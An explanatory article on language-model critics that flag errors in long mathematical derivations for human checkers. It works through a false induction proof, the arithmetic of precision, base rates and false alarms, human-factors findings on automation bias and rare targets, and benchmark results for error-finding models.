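# Critic assistance for people checking long mathematical derivations

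## What a critic does when a person checks a derivation

In critic assistance, a language model helps a person decide whether a mathematical derivation is correct. A *derivation* is a worked solution or proof, written as a chain of steps in ordinary language and symbols. The person, called the *checker*, might be a teacher marking solutions or a referee reviewing a submitted paper. The language model, called the *critic*, reads the same derivation and reports possible errors, and the checker judges each report. Unlike a formal proof checker such as Lean, which mechanically verifies proofs written in a special formal language, a critic works on the derivation as written and can be wrong.

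### Why a long derivation is hard to check

*Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) points out that a single flawed inference can invalidate an entire proof, and the flaw may be tiny. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts written by one of its models. Within days it withdrew three of them over a sign error, according to Liu's *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026).

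An error can also undermine the steps that follow, since they may depend on it. A later step can therefore be a valid inference with an unsupported conclusion. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee (2026), in *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics*, audited eight proofs that Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote for First Proof, a set of questions from mathematicians' own research. One question was whether two probability distributions are equivalent, meaning that they agree on which events have probability zero. The correct answer is no, but the model began from a false claim, which it called "a fundamental result in constructive field theory", and reasoned correctly from there to the wrong answer. A checker who only tests whether each line follows from the previous one would pass nearly all of that proof, and the one bad line looks like background knowledge. All eight proofs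 contained at least one unsupported claim on which the argument depended. Eight is a small sample, and the model was not among the strongest of its time, but the pattern explains why auditing instructions tend to ask for the *first* error. The auditing prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instructs the model to name the earliest flawed step and warns that later steps may depend on it.

Looking up the final answer does not solve the problem, because models often reach correct answers through flawed reasoning, as *Right Is Not Enough* (2025) found on olympiad problems. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) gives blatant examples. In one, the model solved a wrong equation, got x = −827, and wrote the correct value, x = 73, on the next line. In another, the problem required only the sum of two numbers, and the wrong pair had the same sum as the right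 pair (9 + 20 = 7 + 22 = 29). With a proof, there is no answer to look up, since the last line is the statement the author wanted to prove.

### A false proof and three flags

A standard textbook exercise presents an argument that any n lines in the plane, no two of them parallel, meet in one point. The claim is false, because three lines can form a triangle. The argument, given below, uses induction, which means proving a first case and then proving that each case leads to the next.

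1. Two lines that are not parallel cross in exactly one point, so the claim holds for n = 2.
2. Suppose the claim holds for some n ≥ 2, that is, for every set of n lines of which no two are parallel. (This is the induction hypothesis.) Take any n + 1 lines, no two parallel, and call them L₁, L₂, …, Lₙ₊₁.
3. Leave out the last line. By the hypothesis, the n lines L₁ to Lₙ meet in one point, P.
4. Leave out the first line instead. By the hypothesis, the n lines L₂ to Lₙ₊₁ meet in one point, Q.
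5. The lines L₂ to Lₙ belong to both groups, so they pass through both P and Q. Two lines that are not parallel share only one point, so P = Q.
6. All n + 1 lines therefore pass through P. The claim holds for n + 1, and by induction for every n.

Anyone who draws a triangle can see within seconds that the derivation contains an error, but not where the error is. Research derivations are usually harder to check this way, because the statement may well be true even though the proof is wrong, in which case there is no counterexample to find.

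Suppose a critic reads the six steps and returns three flags. A *flag* is a critic's claim that a particular step is wrong or unjustified, along with the reason for the claim.

The overlap flag is correct: "Step 5 fails in going from 2 to 3 lines. The two groups share only one line, so their meeting points need not coincide." To confirm this, the checker puts n = 2 into steps 3 to 5. The groups are then L₁, L₂ and L₂, L₃, with only L₂ in common. P is where L₁ and L₂ cross, and Q is where L₂ and L₃ cross. If L₁ is the x-axis, L₂ the y-axis and L₃ the line x + y = 1, then P is (0, 0) and Q is (0, 1), so the points differ. Step 5 works for every n from 3 upward, because the groups then share at least two lines. But the induction must first pass from 2 to 3, so this one failure invalidates the whole proof.

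The second-set flag reads, "Step 4 is unjustified. Step 3 has already used the hypothesis on one set of n lines, and it may not be applied to a second." This is a *false alarm*, a flag on a sound step. To see that step 4 is sound, the checker has to reread the hypothesis in step 2, which covers every set of n lines with no two parallel, including L₂ to Lₙ₊₁. Someone at ease with induction can check this quickly, but a student who has just met the method, and is uneasy about assuming the claim at all, may find the flag convincing. The flag also directs attention to the step just before the real fault.

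The critic's remark that "the case n = 1 is not mentioned" is true but harmless. The checker looks for anything that depends on that case and finds nothing. The induction starts at 2, and the missing case needs only an extra sentence saying that a single line passes through a point. The same remark would identify a real gap in an induction whose later steps relied on n = 1, so the checker cannot dismiss it from its wording alone.

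Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, build this sorting into a checking system, OSVerify. One part proposes errors, and another classes each as not real, minor or substantial, which corresponds to false alarm, trivial flag and true flag. They add that the line between minor and substantial depends on the task, since a gap may be acceptable in a proof sketch but dangerous in production. According to the report on the open-source models *K2-Horizon* (2026), models tend to confuse important errors with harmless typos, partly because either can involve only a couple of symbols.

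Missing-case flags like the one about n = 1 occur in practice. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026), two mathematically trained reviewers examined 29 flags that a model had raised on AI-written proofs, and confirmed 26. The other three were false alarms with the same cause. The model had compared the proofs with a longer human-written one and flagged as missing a case found only there, although the statement did not require it. To settle those three, the reviewers had to go back to exactly what the statement required.

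### Searching for an error and judging one

The checker searches the derivation for errors and judges errors that someone else has pointed to. Liu describes a human referee as doing both in turn, first suspecting a step and then checking whether the error is real and fatal. A critic takes over some of the searching and leaves the judging to the checker.

Judging a flag should be easier than searching for an error, because a search has to cover every step and every case within each step, and the searcher never knows when to stop. In the lines proof, a checker who tests step 5 with n = 10 finds nine shared lines and no problem. To see the failure, the checker has to think of trying n = 2, which is the case the overlap flag points to.

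Critic assistance predates its use in mathematics and comes from research on scalable oversight, which studies how people can give useful feedback on work that is too hard for them to evaluate alone. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) traces the idea to three proposals from 2018. In iterated amplification, a person tackles a hard question with the help of models that handle its parts. In debate, two models argue against each other before a human judge. In recursive reward modeling, people train models on easier tasks that help with evaluation, then use those models to evaluate harder work. All three depend on the help being easier to judge than the work itself. Saunders and colleagues give the example of software, where verifying a bug is easier than finding one. In their own version, a model writes a critique and a person reads it.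 They tested this on summaries of texts rather than on mathematics.

Direct evidence supports the assumption for models. Nie and colleagues had gpt-oss-120b judge both whole solutions to First Proof problems and single proposed errors in those solutions. They measured the probability that the model rated a randomly chosen bad item as more suspect than a randomly chosen good one, so guessing would score 0.5. The model scored 0.68 on whole solutions and 0.90 on single proposed errors.

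There is less evidence about people. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Oversight for Superhuman AI via Recursive Self-Critiquing*, suggest that a critique of a mathematical proof is easier to assess than the proof, because the critique has already picked out the key steps. They tested the general idea on 32 graduates, using multiple-choice questions that included Chinese high-school mathematics. On the mathematics questions, people who answered directly were right 66% of the time, those who judged a pair of other people's answers were right 82.5% of the time, and those who judged a pair of critiques were right 91% of the time. Each task took about 15 minutes a question. Some of that rise comes from having more people's work to draw on. Majority votes that equalize the total effort give 82%, 87% and 91% respectively.

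The gain shrank when the answers and critiques came from AI models and the questions were harder. Judging critiques instead of answers then added about 3 percentage points with a small model (53% to 56%) and less than 2 with a larger one (69% to 70%). This setup is closer to a person checking a derivation with a critic, although choosing among listed answers is still very different from deciding whether a step in a proof is sound.

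When a flag depends on knowledge that the checker lacks, judging it is no longer easier than finding the error. In another proof that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee audited, the model applied a genuine theorem about certain integrals to a twisted version that the theorem does not cover. If a critic flagged this, the checker would have to compare the theorem's exact conditions with the problem's set-up, and a person who can do that might have found the error unaided.

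False alarms can also take longer to settle than true flags. A checker can confirm that a step is wrong with one counterexample, as in the three lines above for step 5. But to reject the flag "this step is unjustified", the checker has to supply the justification, which in a research paper can mean proving a lemma.

When the critic flags no errors, the checker has nothing to judge and has to do the whole search. Liu reports such a case from a draft proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a number theory problem that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks with three AI systems found no error, but OSVerify then found one that affected three places in the text.

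### What a critic can show the checker

How much of the search for errors a critic takes over depends on what it returns. The fullest output is a flag with its reason. A *verdict* is the critic's overall judgment that the derivation is correct or incorrect. A *step label* marks whether one step is correct, or which step holds the first error. A critic can also return a summary of doubtful places for the checker to examine, without claiming that anything is wrong. For the lines proof, these outputs might look like this.

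| What the critic returns | On the lines proof | What the checker still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Bare verdict | "Incorrect." | Find the faulty step and the reason |
| Step label | "First error: step 5." | Find out why step 5 fails |
| Summary of doubtful places | "Steps 4 and 5 carry the argument; look at small n." | Decide whether there is an error at all |
| Flag with reason | "Step 5 fails from 2 to 3 lines: the groups share only one line." | Try n = 2 |

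If a critic says only "incorrect", the checker learns nothing that the triangle doesn't already show. Saying only "correct" is worse, because the checker has to check the whole derivation to test that verdict. A step label narrows the search to one line, but a checker who then tries step 5 with n = 10 may well conclude that the label is wrong.

Step labels can also miss faults that do not lie in any single step. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee describe a model's attempt at a First Proof question in geometry. The model correctly showed that a surface could be smoothed near each of its corners, but it never checked that the separate smoothings were compatible where they overlapped. Each local step deserves the label "correct", but the proof is incomplete. A critic can use a written flag to explain what is missing between the steps.

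However, explaining what is wrong with an answer is harder than judging whether it is good or bad. Saunders and colleagues tested models on both abilities, using summaries and artificial tasks, and found no clear trend of explanation catching up with judgment as models grew. A critic may therefore judge correctly that a derivation is bad but be unable to produce a usable flag.

### Terms for hits, misses and misplaced trust

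*Precision* is the share of flags that point to real errors. For the lines proof, it is one in three if trivial flags do not count as hits and two in three if they do, so a precision figure means little unless the reader knows how trivial flags were counted. In *AI has its own style in mathematical proving*, 26 of 29 flags were confirmed, a precision of about 90%. *Recall* is the share of real errors that the critic finds. The critic found the one fatal error in the lines proof, so its recall for fatal errors there is 100%. Recall is generally much harder to measure than precision, because someone has to know which errors the critic missed.

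The *base rate* is the share of derivations, or of steps, that contain an error before any checking. If 20 of 100 proofs are wrong, the base rate is 20%. The base rate affects how much effort false alarms waste, because they tend to outnumber true flags when errors are rare.

The remaining terms concern the checker. *Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid more than its accuracy warrants. It can lead to a *commission error*, a mistake the checker makes by accepting wrong advice. For example, a student might strike out step 4 because of the second-set flag. It can also lead to an *omission error*, a real error the checker overlooks because the critic did not flag it. If the critic had returned only the n = 1 flag, a trusting checker would have added a sentence about single lines and passed the proof, missing the fault in step 5. But many people would have missed that fault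 without a critic, so showing that the missing flag caused the oversight requires a comparison with checkers who worked alone.

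## The arithmetic of flags, misses and false alarms

The usefulness of a critic's flags depends partly on how many errors the derivation contains. The calculations below use invented numbers for two imaginary critics. The next section gives measured numbers from tests on derivations with known errors.

### Precision depends on the base rate

Consider one step of a derivation. Let b be the base rate for steps, r the critic's recall and f its false-alarm rate, the probability that it flags a step that is in fact sound. A flag can arise in two ways. Either the step is wrong and the critic catches it, with probability r × b, or the step is sound and the critic flags it anyway, with probability f × (1 − b). Bayes' rule gives the precision as the first probability divided by the sum of the two:

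precision = (r × b) / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

When errors are rare, b is tiny and 1 − b is close to 1, so even a small f can produce more false alarms than true flags. A false-alarm rate of 5% therefore does not mean that 5% of flags are false.

Suppose a derivation has 40 steps and a 30% chance of containing exactly one error, which is equally likely to be in any step. Then b is 0.3/40, or 0.75%. A noisy critic and a quiet critic both have a recall of 0.8, but the noisy one flags 5% of sound steps and the quiet one 0.5%. A hundred such derivations contain on average 30 errors and 3,970 sound steps. Each critic catches 24 of these errors, but the noisy one also raises about 199 false alarms and the quiet one about 20. The noisy critic produces about 2.2 flags per derivation with a precision near 11%, and the quiet critic about 0.44 flags per derivation with a precision near 55%.

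Better recall would hardly help the noisy critic. If it caught every error, its precision would still be only 13%. For half of its flags to point to real errors, its false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.6%. In an 80-step derivation with the same 30% chance of one error, its precision drops to about 6% because there are twice as many sound steps to flag.

The base rate matters just as much. Here are the same two critics on 40-step derivations of different quality.

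| Chance that the derivation contains an error | Precision, noisy critic | Precision, quiet critic |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 1% | 11% |
| 30% | 11% | 55% |
| 90% | 27% | 79% |

On derivations that are rarely wrong, the quiet critic's precision is no higher than the noisy critic's on the original set. So the precision of about 90% that two reviewers found on a set of AI-written proofs is a poor guide to the same critic's precision on carefully revised papers, where errors may be much rarer.

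### When the critic raises no flags

A sound derivation gets no flags if the critic raises no false alarm on any of the 40 steps, which has probability (1 − f)⁴⁰. A flawed derivation gets no flags if the critic misses the error and raises no false alarm on the other 39 steps, which has probability (1 − r) × (1 − f)³⁹. Out of 1,000 derivations, 700 of them sound, the noisy critic flags nothing in about 90 sound ones and 8 flawed ones. The quiet critic flags nothing in about 573 sound ones and 49 flawed ones. With either critic, a derivation with no flags has about an 8% chance of containing an error, compared with 30% before the check.

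The false-alarm rate nearly cancels out here, because the critic raises false alarms on sound and flawed derivations alike. The reassurance from seeing no flags comes almost entirely from the critic's recall. If recall were 0.5, about 18% of the unflagged derivations would contain an error.

The false-alarm rate does determine how often the checker gets this reassurance. The noisy critic is silent on about 10% of derivations and the quiet critic on 62%. A flag from the noisy critic is also weak evidence that the derivation contains an error. That critic flags about 90% of derivations, and 32% of those contain an error, barely more than the 30% of all derivations that do. Of the derivations the quiet critic flags, 66% contain an error.

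### Time and undetected errors

Suppose the checker takes 3 minutes to read a step and 10 minutes to settle a flag, finds 70% of errors by reading alone, and settles every flag correctly. The checker can then work in three ways.

| What the checker does | Minutes, noisy critic | Minutes, quiet critic | Chance of an undetected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads every step, without the critic | 120 | 120 | 0.3 × 0.3 = 9% |
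| Settles flags only | 22 | 4 | 0.3 × 0.2 = 6% |
| Reads every step and settles flags | 142 | 124 | 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 1.8% |

Settling the critic's flags is quicker than reading without the critic, and it is safer only because the critic's recall is higher than the checker's. If the critic's recall were 0.6, settling only the flags would leave an undetected error in 12% of derivations.

Settling the critic's flags and then searching the unflagged steps is safest, but the search finds few further errors. A checker without a critic finds one error per 9.5 hours of reading, while a checker who has already settled the flags needs about 48 hours to find one more, and so might naturally start skipping steps. If the checker searches only a share s of the unflagged steps, the chance of an undetected error is 6% × (1 − 0.7s). This is 1.8% if the checker searches all of them, 3.9% for half, about 5%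 for a quarter and 6% for none.

With these critics, even a checker who skips everything unflagged does better than the 9% of reading alone. But with a weaker critic whose recall is 0.6, a checker who searches less than about 36% of the unflagged steps misses more errors than one with no critic. The experiments on over-trust, discussed later, examine how far people actually stop searching.

The table is also generous in assuming that the checker confirms every true flag. A checker who only settles flags does worse than by reading alone if they wrongly dismiss more than one true flag in eight. For a checker who reads the derivation and settles flags, the limit is three in ten, provided that they never reconsider a step after dismissing its flag. That limit equals the checker's unaided miss rate, so the critic improves this checker's accuracy only if they are better at judging a flagged step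 than at finding the error unprompted.

### When people and critics miss the same errors

The 1.8% figure comes from multiplying the two miss rates, which is correct only if the checker's misses are independent of the critic's. In the worst case, the checker overlooks every error the critic misses. Reading all 40 steps then takes two hours and leaves the chance of an undetected error at 6%.

Some overlap between the critic's misses and the checker's is likely even if the checker ignores the critic while reading, because some errors are hard for both. Suppose half of all errors are easy, and both the critic and the checker always find them. On the hard half, the critic finds 60% and the checker 40%. Their overall recalls are still 0.8 and 0.7, but they both miss 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the hard errors, or 12% of all errors. The chance of an undetected error is then 3.6%, twice what it would be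 if their misses were independent.

Engineers know this problem from other safety systems that rely on two checks. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, modelled a person who examines X-ray films for cancer with a computer's help. Their paper concentrated on the correlation between the person's failures and the machine's, unlike most work on human reliability at the time.

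In laboratory searches, repeated misses seem to be independent for some targets but not for others. In *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target*, people searched the same displays twice. When a display mixed easy and hard-to-see targets, they missed the same kind of target both times in 12.8% of cases, compared with the 6.8% expected by chance. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, describe earlier work in which people looked for a letter T among Ls, and missing a target once had little bearing on missing it again. These experiments compare two searches by the same person, so they don't directly test whether people and language models miss the same things. But a mathematical error is probably more like the hard-to-see target than the T. A false claim presented as a well-known theorem, like the one in Gemini's First Proof answer, could get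 past a critic and a human reader for the same reason.

The model also makes cruder simplifications. It treats all undetected errors as equally serious, although a sign slip may be repairable and a false lemma fatal. It allows 10 minutes for every flag, although false alarms can take longer to settle than true flags. If each false alarm took 20 minutes, settling the noisy critic's flags would take 42 minutes per derivation instead of 22. Finally, it spreads false alarms evenly across derivations. A real critic might raise most of them on a few derivations with unusual notation, leaving more of the others with no flags.

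### The cry-wolf effect

Another assumption, which may not hold, is that the checker treats the hundredth flag as carefully as the first. Human-factors research, the study of how people work with machines, suggests that people who have had many false alarms may respond more slowly to later alarms or ignore them, including the real ones. Researchers call this the *cry-wolf effect*. They distinguish between *compliance*, acting on an alarm when it sounds, and *reliance*, trusting that all is well when it is silent. One would expect false alarms to reduce compliance and misses to reduce reliance.

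Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested this with 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a moving target in place while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge went out of its safe range in 40 of the 80 trials, which lasted 30 seconds each. One group had no aid and another had a perfect alarm. A third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded on 32 of the 40 normal trials. The last group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the failures.

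The false alarms did the most harm. Unaided students scored 3.03 on d′, a measure of how well people tell failures from normal readings (zero means guessing). Students with the false-alarm-prone aid scored significantly worse, at 2.04, while those with the miss-prone aid scored 2.61, which was not reliably different from the unaided score. Students with the false-alarm-prone aid still responded to 93% of true alarms, but they also accepted 35% of the false ones. They steered worse than students with the perfect alarm even when their alarm was silent, so the false alarms had reduced reliance as well as compliance.

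That aid had a precision of 56%, almost the same as the quiet critic's. But it gave false alarms on 80% of normal trials. The quiet critic flags only 18% of sound derivations and the noisy critic flags 87%, so the noisy critic is the closer match.

A milder excess of false alarms did not have the same effect. Wickens and Colcombe (2007), in *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display*, had student pilots steer while watching for aircraft on a collision course. One group of 12 had an alert with equal numbers of false alarms and misses. Another 12 had an alert with four times as many false alarms as misses and a precision of about 70%. The second group responded about a second later in some conditions but detected conflicts far better, with a d′ of 3.38 against 1.89. Wickens and Colcombe could not fully explain such a large improvement. They warned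 against extending the result to systems that look for very rare events, where precision may be well below 50%.

Evidence from real workplaces is also mixed. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, examined radar tracks around 497 alerts at five control centers. Of these alerts, 47% were false, but controllers at centers with more false alerts were no slower to respond to true ones and no more likely to ignore them. Controllers had often acted before the alert sounded. This suggests that false alarms do less damage when people first assess the situation themselves, which for a checker would mean reading the derivation before the flags.

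Even when people keep responding to alerts, false alarms can make their work harder. Diack, Blundell and Li (2024), in *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers’ situation awareness*, report on a system in which 99.9% of the reviewed alerts were false. Of the 26 controllers they surveyed, 73% reported a higher workload and 38% a poorer grasp of the traffic situation. The review *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* found that alerts had mainly negative effects in 30 of 48 studies, and that nursing staff sometimes disabled or avoided alarms.

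The closest comparison with mathematics is software, where programs called static analyzers scan code for possible faults. A developer has to reason through each warning, much as a checker does with a flag. *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026) reports that false positives are a main reason developers ignore or abandon these programs.

The cry-wolf effect should be weaker when checking a proof than when monitoring a gauge. The derivation does not change while the checker thinks, there is usually no second task, and a flag comes with a reason, whereas the students' alarm was a single spoken word. A checker can therefore judge each flag on its merits, but settling the flags takes about 93 minutes for every real error with the noisy critic, compared with 18 minutes with the quiet one. A busy checker might reasonably stop using the noisy critic for that reason alone, even if they remain attentive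 and do not distrust it unduly.

People also underuse aids that are quite good. McCarley (2020) gave participants an automated aid with a d′ of 3, along with an estimate of its certainty on each trial. Participants' performance with the aid came close to that of the least efficient of McCarley's comparison models, and pairs of people combined their judgments much more efficiently. The 1.8% in the table, which assumes that the checker uses every true flag, is therefore probably optimistic.

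### The search for a reliability threshold

Researchers have tried to find the reliability below which an aid is worse than none. The best-known estimate is 0.70, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.77, from *The benefits of imperfect diagnostic automation* (Wickens and Dixon, 2007). *Separation Management* (Rein, Masalonis and colleagues, 2012) describes their method. Wickens and Dixon took 35 comparisons from 16 studies in which people worked both with an imperfect aid and without one. They scored each comparison by whether the aid made performance significantly better, significantly worse or neither, then fitted a line relating the scores to the aid's reliability, the share of all cases in which it was right. The estimate is the reliability at which this line crossed from harm to benefit.

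The threshold is less certain than that interval suggests. Rein and colleagues, working for the US Federal Aviation Administration, repeated the analysis using the size of each effect instead of its statistical significance. With 34 comparisons from 12 studies, they got a similar threshold of 0.65, but the interval ran from 0.39 to 0.72. There would be no threshold without the only two studies that found an aid made performance worse. Both came from the same research group, and one was the published version of the gauge experiment above.

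Rein and colleagues also found no reliable relationship between an aid's precision and its benefit. In one study, students searching artificial displays did much better with an aid whose precision was only 23%. An aid with low precision can therefore still be useful, at least when a person can dismiss a false alarm at a glance.

Applying the 0.70 threshold to a critic requires deciding what counts as a case. If every step counts, the noisy critic is right 95% of the time and the quiet critic 99%, so both pass. But a critic that never flagged anything would also be right on 99% of steps. If sound steps that the critic doesn't flag are excluded, the scores are roughly 10% and 48%, and both critics fail. If each derivation counts as one case, with any flag meaning "incorrect", the scores are 38% and 82%, and only the quiet critic passes. Rein and colleagues had the same problem with a system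 that predicts aircraft conflicts. It passed when they counted all the cases where it correctly gave no alert, and failed when they counted none of them.

### Rare errors are easier to miss

The model holds the checker's own recall at 0.7 regardless of how many derivations contain errors. Research on visual search suggests that people miss more targets when targets are rare (the *low-prevalence effect*). The effect became widely known through *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), in which Wolfe and colleagues varied how often a display contained the target. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that people in that experiment missed 7% of targets when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when 1% did.

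Experts show the effect too. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 100 mammograms, 50 of them showing cancer, into the normal work of 14 radiologists over nine months. Only about 1% of all the cases they read in that time had cancer, and they missed 30% of the 50 cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 in a single session, knowing it was a study, and missed 12%. False positives rose from 20% to 27%, but this difference was not statistically significant. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that the two settings differed in more than prevalence. In the clinic, the radiologists had real patients to consider, which should if anything have made them more careful.

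The effect seems to grow as targets become rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes Mitroff and Biggs's analysis of data from a mobile game in which players screen luggage. Players found 92% of the items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, but only 27% of those that appeared in fewer than 0.15%.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 effects from 29 publications. When targets were rare, the amount of evidence people wanted before reporting one shifted greatly, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not consistently change. The shift was greater when people learned after each trial whether they had been right. The average shift reported may be too high, since smaller studies tended to report larger effects. Checkers rarely learn straight away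 whether a proof contained an error, so experiments with immediate feedback may also exaggerate the shift that would occur in proof checking.

Lapses of attention and haste also contribute to misses. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared targets that appeared 10% and 50% of the time in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, and attribute most of the misses to wandering attention. According to *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), people respond faster when targets are rare, and readily avoid many of the resulting misses. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no sign of the prevalence effect in a medical search task, perhaps because the task was easy.

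Checking a proof is more like reading a mammogram than watching a gauge. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that older vigilance studies used signals that soon vanished, while a screening image stays in view until the reader moves on. A proof also stays in view, and its reader has to decide when to stop looking and whether a doubtful passage is bad enough to report. The rarity of targets seems to influence both decisions. But someone searching an image usually knows what the target looks like and can often recognize it on sight, whereas an error in a proof may look exactly like a correct step until the reader works through it. Miss rates from visual search therefore cannot be applied to mathematics, although a similar drop in effort when errors are rare is plausible.

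Adding a second searcher may not be enough to counter the effect. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven changes that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including having two people search together. The only one that improved detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback, but this also increased false alarms.

A critic could make the problem worse, because errors are rarer in the derivations it doesn't flag. In the worked case, 30% of all derivations contain an error, but only about 8% of the unflagged ones do. A checker who learns to expect no errors in these may read them less carefully. For a checker who reads every step and settles every flag, a drop in recall from 0.7 to 0.5 on errors the critic missed would raise the share of derivations with an undetected error from 1.8% to 3%.

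## Tests of critics on derivations with known errors

To measure how often a critic misses errors or raises false alarms, researchers need derivations whose errors they already know. A checker who reviews only the steps the critic flags cannot find more errors than the critic does, so the critic's measured recall is an upper limit on the checker's.

### Where the known errors come from

In some tests, experts read model-written solutions and mark where any errors occur. Their labels also show which solutions are sound, so the test can count false alarms. But labeling takes a lot of expert time, and the experts often disagree. The Open Proof Corpus, Hard2Verify and DeepSeekMath-V2, discussed later, also rely on human labels.

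It takes less work to plant an error in a sound derivation, and the tester then knows exactly what is wrong. The report on the *K2-Horizon* models warns that planted errors can be unlike those that arise in practice. They may also be too easy. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives this as a possible reason why its review system improved less on withdrawn papers than on synthetic errors.

Other tests use papers that their authors later corrected or withdrew. The authors, and sometimes referees, initially missed these errors, so the errors resemble those a checker faces. But a critic may also flag a real error that the authors never noticed. That flag is counted as wrong because it matches no recorded correction, so the measured precision is a lower bound.

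### ProcessBench and the first wrong step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) contains 3,400 model-written solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level. The critic must identify the first wrong step or answer that every step is correct. Researchers still use the test, for example in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026).

Three people with doctoral-level expertise labeled each solution, and up to two more joined when they disagreed. Zheng and colleagues dropped a solution if no three labelers agreed, which happened about 30% of the time even though the labelers had reference solutions. They acknowledge that the dropped solutions may include the hardest ones, in which case the scores overstate the critics' ability.

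The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on sound ones, so it is low if either accuracy is low. On one olympiad-level set, Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct accepted 97% of sound solutions but located the first error in about 20% of flawed ones, and scored 32.5. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct located the first error in 32% of flawed solutions but accepted fewer than 2% of sound ones, and scored 2.8.

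The best model tested in 2024 was OpenAI's o1-mini, which reasons at length before answering. Its average score was 87.9, compared with 61.9 for GPT-4o. On the hardest set, o1-mini located the first error in 75% of flawed solutions and accepted 92% of sound ones. GPT-4o's rates were 45% and 66%. But the flawed solutions in that set averaged fewer than nine steps, so these results are weak evidence of how well either model would check long derivations.

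### From short solutions to research papers

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, tested critics on whole papers. Their test, SPOT, contains 83 papers from ten scientific fields, with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. A flag counted as correct only if it correctly located and described one of these errors, and every other flag counted as a false alarm. The best model, OpenAI's o3, had a recall of 21.1% and a precision of 6.1%, so about one flag in 16 matched a known error.

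Those figures cover all the errors, and o3 did better on the mathematical ones. Only 37 of the errors were in equations or proofs, while many of the rest were duplicated images or inconsistent data. o3 found 62.6% of the equation and proof errors in at least one of four attempts.

One of the papers, in algebraic geometry, had a gap that undermined two of its main theorems. Both o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged problems only in Section 3, the one part that the gap did not affect. An expert found that o3 had objected to a correct use of the Eichler–Shimura isomorphism, a result linking geometry to modular forms. A checker without that expertise could have spent a long time examining o3's objection and still missed the gap.

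Models from 2026 find many more errors. The *K2-Horizon* report introduces MathErrataBench, a set of 200 preprints, mainly in numerical analysis, with 717 known issues drawn mostly from the authors' later corrections. GPT-6 Astra found 77.4% of the issues, including 45 of the 47 serious ones. Claude Opus 5.5 found 53.8% and Claude Fable 5.1 found 51.9%. On average, models found 50% of the issues in formal results and 35% of those in passages that claim more than the mathematics supports.

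This test measures only recall, so it doesn't penalize extra flags. GPT-6 Astra raised about 15 flags per paper, while the other models raised between 2 and 7. It found 555 known issues with roughly 3,000 flags. Some of the remaining flags may be correct, but a checker would still have to review them. At the 10 minutes per flag assumed earlier, checking all 15 flags would take two and a half hours per paper.

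The results also show that critics tend to miss the same errors. There were 72 issues that all 11 tested models missed. If the models had missed issues independently, the expected number, calculated by multiplying their miss rates, would have been less than one. Adding a second or third critic may therefore help much less than the critics' separate recall figures suggest.

Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, measured both precision and recall on 16 AI-written proofs from the second batch of First Proof. Human referees had identified 24 errors in the proofs, and a flag counted as correct only if it gave the right reason. GPT-5.5 found 54% of the errors with 76% precision. When the model first rewrote each proof as self-contained blocks and checked each block separately, recall rose to 66% and precision was 77%. That method would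 show a person checking these proofs about 16 of the 24 errors, along with about five false alarms.

That precision is far higher than o3's on SPOT, but the two figures are not directly comparable. Thirteen of the 16 proofs were flawed, and precision rises with the proportion of flawed proofs. Barkallah and colleagues also kept only proofs on which the referees agreed, and left out one AI system whose proofs contained many errors.

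Running a critic several times and pooling its flags can raise recall, but it adds false alarms. On 100 papers with errors that their authors later corrected, GPT-5.4 mini still missed about 40% of the known errors after eight runs, and it raised several flags per paper that matched no known error. Extra runs barely raised GPT-5.5's recall on the First Proof set. A model seems to miss some errors no matter how many times it is run, which fits Liu's case of a draft that passed twelve rounds of AI checks.

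### Eight reviews of each textbook proof

Fang, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Mathematical Proof Supervision from Structured Textbooks*, compared a critic's verdicts with those of human experts. Their critic, GPT-5.6 Luna, reviewed each model-written solution to a textbook problem eight times, with access to a reference solution. It rejected the solution if any review found a substantive error.

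The experts, who had mathematics doctorates or comparable qualifications, judged 600 solutions without seeing the critic's verdicts. The sample had 100 solutions from each of six university subjects and deliberately included many on which the eight reviews disagreed. Fang and colleagues weighted the results to represent the full set of solutions.

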